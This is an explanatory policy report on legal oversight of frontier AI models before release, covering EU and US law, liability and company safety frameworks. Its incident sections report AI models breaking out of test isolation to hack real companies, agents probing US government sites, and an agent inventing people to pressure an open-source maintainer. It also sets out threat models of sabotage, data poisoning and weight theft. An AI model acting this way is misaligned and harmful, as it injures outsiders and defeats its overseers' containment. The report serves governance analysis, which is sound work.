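# Legally enforceable oversight of AI development decisions before release

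## What happens before an AI model is released, and how law can reach it

Legally enforceable oversight of AI development means using law to supervise the choices an AI company makes about a model before the public can use it. These choices include whether to start or continue training, whether to let staff work with the unfinished model, whether to have it do part of the company's own research, and whether to release it. The companies in question are frontier developers, the small group that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, known as frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI.

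Most law on dangerous products starts to apply when a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that AI law has inherited its assumptions from product law: development ends before use begins, the risk comes from outside users, and legal duties begin at market entry. These assumptions fit a toaster or a car reasonably well but fit a frontier model badly, because the developer is usually the model's first user and may use it heavily.

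### From buying chips to the release decision

Development starts with a budget. Training a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. At that price, executives and usually the board make the decision, and the company either builds up its own computing power or rents it from a provider. No model exists yet that could misbehave, but the money committed makes it harder to stop later, and the size of the planned run gives a first, rough indication of how capable the model will be.

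The usual measure of that size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A simple estimate multiplies the number of chips by the useful operations each completes per second and by the length of the run in seconds. If 100,000 chips each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they complete 4 × 10^19 per second. At that rate, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

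Training compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before a model exists, so it can trigger legal duties before any testing. But it has become a weaker proxy for danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computing power when the model is used. Developers can also train a small model on a stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation, to reproduce much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Bommasani and colleagues call compute thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Jurisdictions set these thresholds at different levels. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US bills tend to set high thresholds, while the EU sets a lower one and can also designate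 individual models below it.

The training run has two main parts. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalizes unwanted ones. Research teams carry out the training, and senior managers decide whether to start and whether to continue.

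Modern reinforcement learning often gives the model tools and a task, so a half-trained model can already act on other computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives three reasons why the company wants tight controls in the research stage: the model has not finished its safety training, the set-ups can be larger than anything offered to the public (OpenAI put 10,000 AI agents to work on one mathematics problem), and a great many actions happen without a person checking each one.

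On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to end the job. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August. Continuing a run is therefore itself a decision, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier run of this kind.

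While training a model, the developer saves intermediate versions, or snapshots, which it tests, trains further and sometimes gives to staff. Some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, so researchers can use them to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Research teams, well below the board, probably make the decisions about a particular snapshot.

Snapshots can behave worse than the released model. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concerns a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced in April 2026. By Anthropic's account, nearly all the severe incidents occurred on earlier internal versions. An inspector who looked only at the finished model would have missed most of them. Outsiders occasionally see a snapshot. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates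 its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, 47 days before release. It relied on remote access to the model and information Anthropic chose to share.

Internal deployment begins when the developer starts using a model for real work inside the company. At OpenAI, the model must first pass a safety review, and an internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decision. After that, 日本時事新聞 reports, the model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its models as agents, according to IST.

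Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at roughly six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. Developers often use the models for AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models and safety research among the tasks. It also cites Anthropic's figure that staff experienced a fourfold productivity gain on average with Mythos Preview.

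An AI model can cause harm before it has any customers. Delaney and colleagues consider two sources of harm: a model that acts on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who misuses it. Either could sabotage research, such as by poisoning the data that will train the next model. An insider could use the model for a cyberattack or for weapons work. Someone, or the model itself, could also copy out the weights, the numbers that make up the model, after which the developer's safeguards would no longer apply. Outsiders notice very little of a model's internal use because, as Kwon and Casper point out, it doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a product on sale does. Regulators therefore rely on what the company decides to disclose.

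Safety testing runs throughout this process rather than as a separate stage. The developer chooses most of the tests and judges the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, hacking ability and the model's own conduct. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by that conduct from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outside testers take part by agreement, and CSIS notes that five large companies have such agreements with CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

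The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a model's performance on tests does not reliably predict its real-world risk, and that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused staff use of a model built for long tasks after internal use revealed behavior that earlier tests had not caught. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that nobody had told them to target. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more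 capable.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The committee has exercised its power, twice formally requesting a delay, according to court testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The framework also applies before release. Once a model under development reaches the "Critical" capability level, OpenAI requires safeguards whether or not it plans to deploy the model. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems.

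A developer usually decides how to release a model as well as whether to release it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model in two forms, with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted organizations. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall them afterwards, so release is the last point at which any overseer can change the outcome for an open-weight model.

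### An invented example: Developer A

Developer A is an invented company, used only to make later arithmetic concrete. It has $20 billion in annual revenue. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the 10^26 threshold in California's frontier law. It then uses the model internally for 70 days. It expects release to add $10 million a day in revenue.

Seventy days is longer than the known minimum for Mythos Preview and much shorter than the period for GPT-4. If the model was good enough to sell on the first day of internal use, the wait costs Developer A $700 million, or 3.5% of a year's revenue. But some of that time goes to work that any product would need. Still, everyone in the company can calculate what each further day of checking costs, while the benefit is uncertain and goes largely to other people.

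### Three kinds of rule

Three kinds of rule might govern those 70 days: product regulation, voluntary commitments and development-stage duties. They differ in when they start to bind, who writes them and what happens after a breach.

| Kind of rule | When does it start to bind? | Who writes its content? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product regulation | When a company sells or supplies the product, or puts it into service | Legislators and regulators, often with technical standards bodies | Fines, or an order to correct, withdraw or recall the product |
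| Voluntary commitment | Whenever the developer chooses, including before training | The developer, alone or in talks with governments and other companies | No legal penalty under the commitment itself; criticism and loss of trust |
| Development-stage duty | At a point before release that the law fixes, such as the start of training or of internal use | Legislators set the duty; the developer may write much of the detail | A legal sanction, such as a fine or an order to stop |

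Suppose Developer A skips a safety review and gives its new model to all its engineers on day 1. A rule that covers only products does not apply until about day 71, when the first customer gets access. If the company had promised the review, it has broken that promise, and journalists may report this if they find out. If the law requires the review during development, the company breaks the law on day 1, whether or not it ever releases the model.

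Actual laws mix these types. The EU AI Act is based largely on product regulation, but some of its provisions may apply to a company's own use of a model. State frontier AI laws in California and New York impose duties during development but let companies decide most of what those duties contain. A developer must describe how it manages risk, including risk from internal use, and then do what it described. Delaney and colleagues observe that these laws set no minimum standard for the plan. A cautious developer therefore takes on stricter legal duties than a careless one.

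Companies have adjusted to this mixture of law and voluntary practice. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond those requirements. The same safety team may therefore work under both documents, with a regulator able to enforce only part of what it does.

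### What makes a duty enforceable

A rule is legally enforceable, as the term is used here, when it sets a duty specific enough to breach, someone can detect a breach, someone is entitled to act on it, and the breach carries a sanction. If any of these is missing, compliance is largely voluntary, even if a legislature passed the rule.

A law that requires only a plan, and accepts any plan, imposes little or no duty. Detecting violations is the harder problem before release. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel developers to disclose. On their reading, California's law gives the authorities confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but neither the underlying test data nor an independent way to verify the summaries. If Developer A left an awkward result out of its summary, the state would probably learn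 of it only from an employee, if at all. One proposed remedy is to give examiners continuing access inside the company.

A regulator's power to act can also begin too late. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would let regulators demand code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper find that its enforcement applies only once a developer releases a system externally. Developer A could run its model internally for 70 days, or much longer, before the regulator could enforce the Act.

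Finally, the sanction has to matter to the company that faces it. Developer A expects release to bring in $10 million a day, so a $1 million fine would equal two hours and 24 minutes of revenue, while an order to wait 30 days would cost it $300 million.

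## Where product regulation starts and what it misses

Legislators considering new duties for AI developers need to know how far existing product law reaches. The European Union's AI Act is the most complete example. It grew out of EU product safety law, which lets manufacturers develop what they like but requires them to meet certain requirements before the first sale. Authorities then monitor the market for dangerous goods.

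The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, follows this pattern closely. It bans certain AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, but the legislators added that the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying ability to generate or alter images. A company breaks the law when it markets or puts into service a system that is meant to produce such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards.

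### When the AI Act starts to apply

The Act applies when an AI system or a general-purpose model is placed on the market, or when a system is put into service. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines "placing on the market" as making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to whoever will use it or "for own use in the Union".

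The second definition mentions only systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is a model plus the interface, tools and permissions that let it do something. Article 2 covers companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Most of the legal argument about internal deployment comes from this difference.

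Article 2 also contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. The legislators explained in recital 25 of the Act that they wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. (Recitals are the explanatory statements that precede a law's articles.)

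Developers who rely on the testing exemption must still obey other EU law, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. A company that mistakenly leaves an internet connection open during what it believes is a simulation is probably not testing in real-world conditions under this definition. Several companies were in roughly this position in 2026.

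### Whether internal deployment counts

Suppose Developer A is based in California and gives its new model to engineers in Paris as a coding agent. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out several ways the Act could apply. The company has supplied a system for its own use in the Union, which fits the definition of putting into service, and the Act covers foreign providers. The Paris engineers also use the system under the company's authority, which could make the company a "deployer", the Act's word for a professional user. If the system runs only in California but the Paris office uses its output, the Act could still apply, because it covers foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the Union. If Developer A has no staff in the Union and sends nothing there, none of these arguments works.

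Covering only the system would achieve little, because the Act reserves its heavier requirements for high-risk systems, and an in-house coding agent probably isn't one. The duties that matter for a frontier developer attach to the model. To reach the model, Pistillo relies on recital 97, under which a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Most serious internal deployment would meet this condition, since a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work. Without this reading, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover weak, specialized systems used in-house but leave out the most capable models.

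There are good arguments on the other side. Article 2 does not mention putting models into service, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 itself exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A recital also cannot override an article. Pistillo uses that rule to reject a broad research exemption in recital 109, and a developer could use it against recital 97.

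The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes the middle position that a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The Commission bases its enforcement on this reading, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether it is correct. For Developer A, the question is whether a model that helps to write its successor is "essential" to the successor. The company could argue that its engineers would have managed without the model, but that argument becomes less convincing as AI does more of the work.

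Developer A might instead claim that its automated AI research is exempt as "scientific research". Pistillo thinks this would usually fail, because the exemption requires a single purpose and recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. The Act doesn't define either kind, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the failure would be exempt, but a model used to make the next training run more efficient would not. The analogy is helpful but far from exact, because the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law does not use scale to define research.

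Even if Pistillo is right on every point, Article 2(8) still exempts at least some of the work before the first internal use, which could include pre-training and much of post-training. It may also be hard to say when that first use happened. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass gradually from experiment to everyday tool, with no moment that clearly counts as deployment. Only the developer would have the records to show when the first use occurred.

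### Duties that reach back into development

The Act does apply during development if the model is intended for the EU market. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that could create "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the Union. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developer A plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations, 30 times the threshold. At 4 × 10^19 operations per second, it would pass the threshold just under three days into an 87-day run. But it knows the size of the run beforehand, so the two-week notification period could begin and end before training starts.

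The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks (including those from development itself), report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft. It must also keep records of how it trained the model and hand them over on request. Pistillo reads the risk duties as covering the model's whole life, and the EU's Code of Practice for these models supports that reading.

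It is much less clear how this works in practice. The Commission had said that the AI Office, its enforcement arm, would clarify what providers must do during development. It then published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) two weeks before the duties began to apply. As the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines contain no significant explanation of the duties during development, and they tie the obligations to when a model first becomes available on the EU market.

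A developer that intends to sell its model in Europe has duties during training, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026. These duties may not apply if the developer has no such plan. It could train a model in California, use it there for a year to automate research, and only then decide whether to sell it in Europe. The EU would have little legal basis to intervene during that year, when the risk may be greatest.

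### Liability after harm

Courts can also make a developer pay for damage after it happens. Liability has the advantage over regulation that nobody has to predict what will go wrong, and the threat of a lawsuit is present at every stage of development. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software supplied commercially, so harm from purely internal use would more likely fall under ordinary negligence law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, it would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and would have let the attorney general seek damages if they failed to.

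Liability works badly when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose Developer A's internal model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. Another 70 days of checking would remove the risk and cost $700 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the checking is worth the cost. But if Developer A could never pay more than $20 billion, its expected liability is only $200 million, and it saves money by skipping the checks. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it. Liability also depends on victims knowing they have a claim, and in 2026 some victims didn't know they had one.

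Money also can't undo every kind of harm. For example, a developer cannot recall stolen weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how a developer might use a dangerously misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) to build new models, update old ones and monitor the company's security. One failure could then spread through everything the company makes. Pistillo notes a related worry that AI systems that design their successors could improve too fast for people to understand or control the results. If such harms are plausible, waiting for proof means waiting until it is too late to act. This is the best reason for overseeing development directly, but it rests on forecasts, and the harms that have occurred before release so far are much smaller.

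### What happened during tests in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were supposed to break into fictional targets and had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

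The incidents caused limited harm. In one case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it placed malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it in about an hour. In the third, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

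Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training that should make a model behave as its developer intends. It revised that view in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts and confirming a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also admitted that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, given that they were based on what Claude wrote. Its checks before release had not indicated a problem this serious. METR agreed to investigate independently.

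Meta and Google confirmed similar events. CNN covered Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while testing frontier models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28. The institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure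 its maintainer, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI knew of no resulting harm but treated the matter as a serious security incident.

AISI partly blamed its own set-up. It had given the models tasks with no apparent solution, Cyber Daily reported, and had not realized that it needed to tell them not to manipulate people. But it also had not expected such severe behavior. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the open-source project.

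These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone can buy it. The early version of Opus 4.6 and the internal research model behind one of the July cases were clearly not products. The AISI case is weaker evidence because Anthropic had published its safety documentation for Mythos 5 by the end of July.

These incidents do not show that models are plotting against their developers. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. In every test, the model was told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases mainly as failures of containment. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* records a similar doubt about whether the models were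 escaping on their own. Anthropic's later work partly addresses these doubts. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real life.

The incidents are also weak evidence of how often such things happen. The three cases in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that rate mostly reflects how rarely an open connection, a hard task and a model that would use the connection came together. A law might not have prevented the incidents, since Anthropic already intended to keep these tests offline. A duty to verify the isolation and watch the logs might have helped, and Anthropic names both as measures that could have exposed the problem sooner. The evidence is stronger that a law could have helped uncover them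 earlier, since the January incident stayed hidden until August and Anthropic only started looking after another company had published its own failure.

### The case for starting at release

Regulators know least about a model early in its development. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favor regulating frontier developers, accept that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Some capabilities may not be settled until training ends. A regulator that stepped in during training would often be guessing. And if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

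Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that ignorance is a reason to collect information early. They would apply the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year, regardless of the properties of any single model. Waiting until release wouldn't remove the ignorance, since Anthropic's checks before release missed the faults that the incidents exposed. This is a convincing argument for records, tests and reports, but a much weaker one for an order to stop training. If a developer with full access to its model can't tell whether it is dangerous, an official with less access will sometimes stop a safe model and sometimes let a dangerous one through.

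A second argument for product rules is that harm depends on use. The same model can find a security flaw so that someone can fix it or so that someone can exploit it, and the law can punish the exploitation without regulating the model. This approach also leaves developers free to experiment. But it assumes that users can prevent the harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users can rarely tell if training has left a model inclined to deceive people, and that the users themselves may be the victims. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading of HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, is that a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media.

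Their reply shows that customers are often the wrong people to regulate, but not that the law must regulate training. Use-based rules could cover a developer's own use of a model from the first day of internal deployment. That would address much of what worries people about automated research, but not an accident during a training run, such as the one that led OpenAI to stop training its most capable models in September. The 2026 tests also give some support to the argument for regulating use, because the models' behavior depended heavily on what people had asked them to do.

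The EU's legislators gave freedom of research as a reason for the exclusions in the AI Act. Kwon and Casper, who want better oversight of internal deployment, also warn that a badly defined scope could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. But other fields accept supervision before anything reaches the market. Drug companies submit their trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration before they test on people, and inspectors work on site at nuclear plants. REACH's research exemption requires chemists to control exposure to the substance. A law that applied only to the largest training runs or the richest developers would exempt almost every university.

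The comparison fits safety research inside those large developers less well. Researchers there sometimes need to build models that deceive or misbehave, and these would be the first models covered by a rule aimed at dangerous ones. An exemption for this research would be sensible but open to abuse, because the purpose of research can change within a few months. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that discovers a new way for models to learn, which the company then adopts for its next generation of products.

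The last objection is that oversight would be burdensome. When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, it acknowledged that compliance had been "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Standards for supervising a training run are probably less mature than standards for products, so the same thing could happen again. Delaying a model also does harm, including to customers who would have benefited from it.

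But very few companies would bear the direct cost of rules on development. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, all spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, whereas rules on use fall on every business that adopts AI. The group of frontier developers covered might not stay small. Critics of SB 1047 warned that its threshold of 10^26 operations would cover more companies as computing became cheaper, and its sponsors later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Different rules in different states would also raise compliance costs. Newsweek reported in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) that California lawmakers introduced proposals in December 2026 that would cover training and internal use. A draft bill in Congress would set up a federal framework and block state laws on model development for three years.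 A single federal regime would be cheaper to follow, but if it were weak, the states could do little about development until the three years were over.

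## What voluntary commitments have and have not secured

Until such proposals become law, a frontier developer's own promises govern much of what it does before release. The most detailed promises are in its safety framework, a written policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

### How a company safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. A company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it would need special precautions. The company tests its models as it develops them, and if a model reaches that level, the company adds the promised safeguards before going further.

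OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level below its "Critical" level. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Only the Critical level restricts decisions such as whether to continue training.

Other companies have similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with capability thresholds, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* explains that the 2025 policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI shared a basic structure, although each company had its own name for the thresholds. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, differ from most of the others in relying heavily on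 benchmark scores.

Writing the rule early helps because the company decides what is too dangerous before it has a finished model and a launch date. But the company also runs the tests, interprets the rule and can rewrite it whenever it likes.

### Whether the leading developers weakened their promises

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that in the past two years the three leading developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. ARI does not list the documents it means, but Gallagher describes an example from each company in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to safety policies, so the examples are a critic's selection, though they include the companies' replies.

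Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if a model crossed a threshold and the matching safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If the company found that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to accept a ruinous slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In its new policy, quoted by Futurism, it wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

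Karnofsky's point also applies to legislation. If crossing a legal threshold triggered an expensive pause, a developer would have the same reason to find that its model was just below it, unless someone else measured the model.

Shortly before California's frontier law took effect, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. By Gallagher's account, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The promise to pause was in the policy that California could not enforce. OpenAI also keeps separate documents, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the legal one. A company may have innocent reasons for this, such as wanting to experiment with rules stricter than the law. But it can also then weaken its stricter promises without changing the ones that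 a regulator can enforce.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. On OpenAI's reading, then, it is hard to see what would reliably trigger the safeguards. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the model was released.

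The evidence against Google is weaker. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, Google misdescribed the model for seven days, but it may still have done the tests it had promised.

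The Future of Life Institute's wider review, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), supports ARI. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. No company scored above C+ overall, or above D+ for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and its chair, Max Tegmark, used the results to say that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The grades reflect the reviewers' judgment, but anyone can check the changes to the pledges.

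A precise threshold helps little if nobody enforces it. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply to a coding model.

### What OpenAI held back in August and September

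Safety frameworks sometimes restrain the companies that write them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed development, as its framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the company was acting on test results rather than on misconduct by the model. By September 11, five weeks after the announcement, it had launched GPT-6 Astra.

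Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold later in August and moved resources into safety. eWeek added that the company was rewriting its safety rules and tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

OpenAI's September pause began after a model in training got onto the internet. The pause became public on September 25, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents did not appear to expose confidential information. OpenAI said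 it expected to need to pause again as AI develops.

On September 28, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI never released that version. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

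No law required these steps, but OpenAI was under a lot of pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions employee resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and security disclosures. Lawmakers were calling for a slowdown, and the government had already restricted or delayed some releases in June. OpenAI also faced a class action over the Hugging Face break-in (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The company was short of computing power and had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, so a pause in training may have set it back less than usual.

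President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI's restraint seems to have come mainly from its staff, its critics and its own alarm at what its models had done.

Outsiders cannot separate these causes, but the timing is revealing. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had no legal duty to stop at either time, and it paused only after the harm had happened.

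The pauses were still costly. If Developer A stopped training for 11 days, as OpenAI did in September, and its release slipped by the same amount, it would lose $110 million in revenue, far more than many fines. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to resume, and its rivals had no obligation to stop with it.

### Promises that governments brokered

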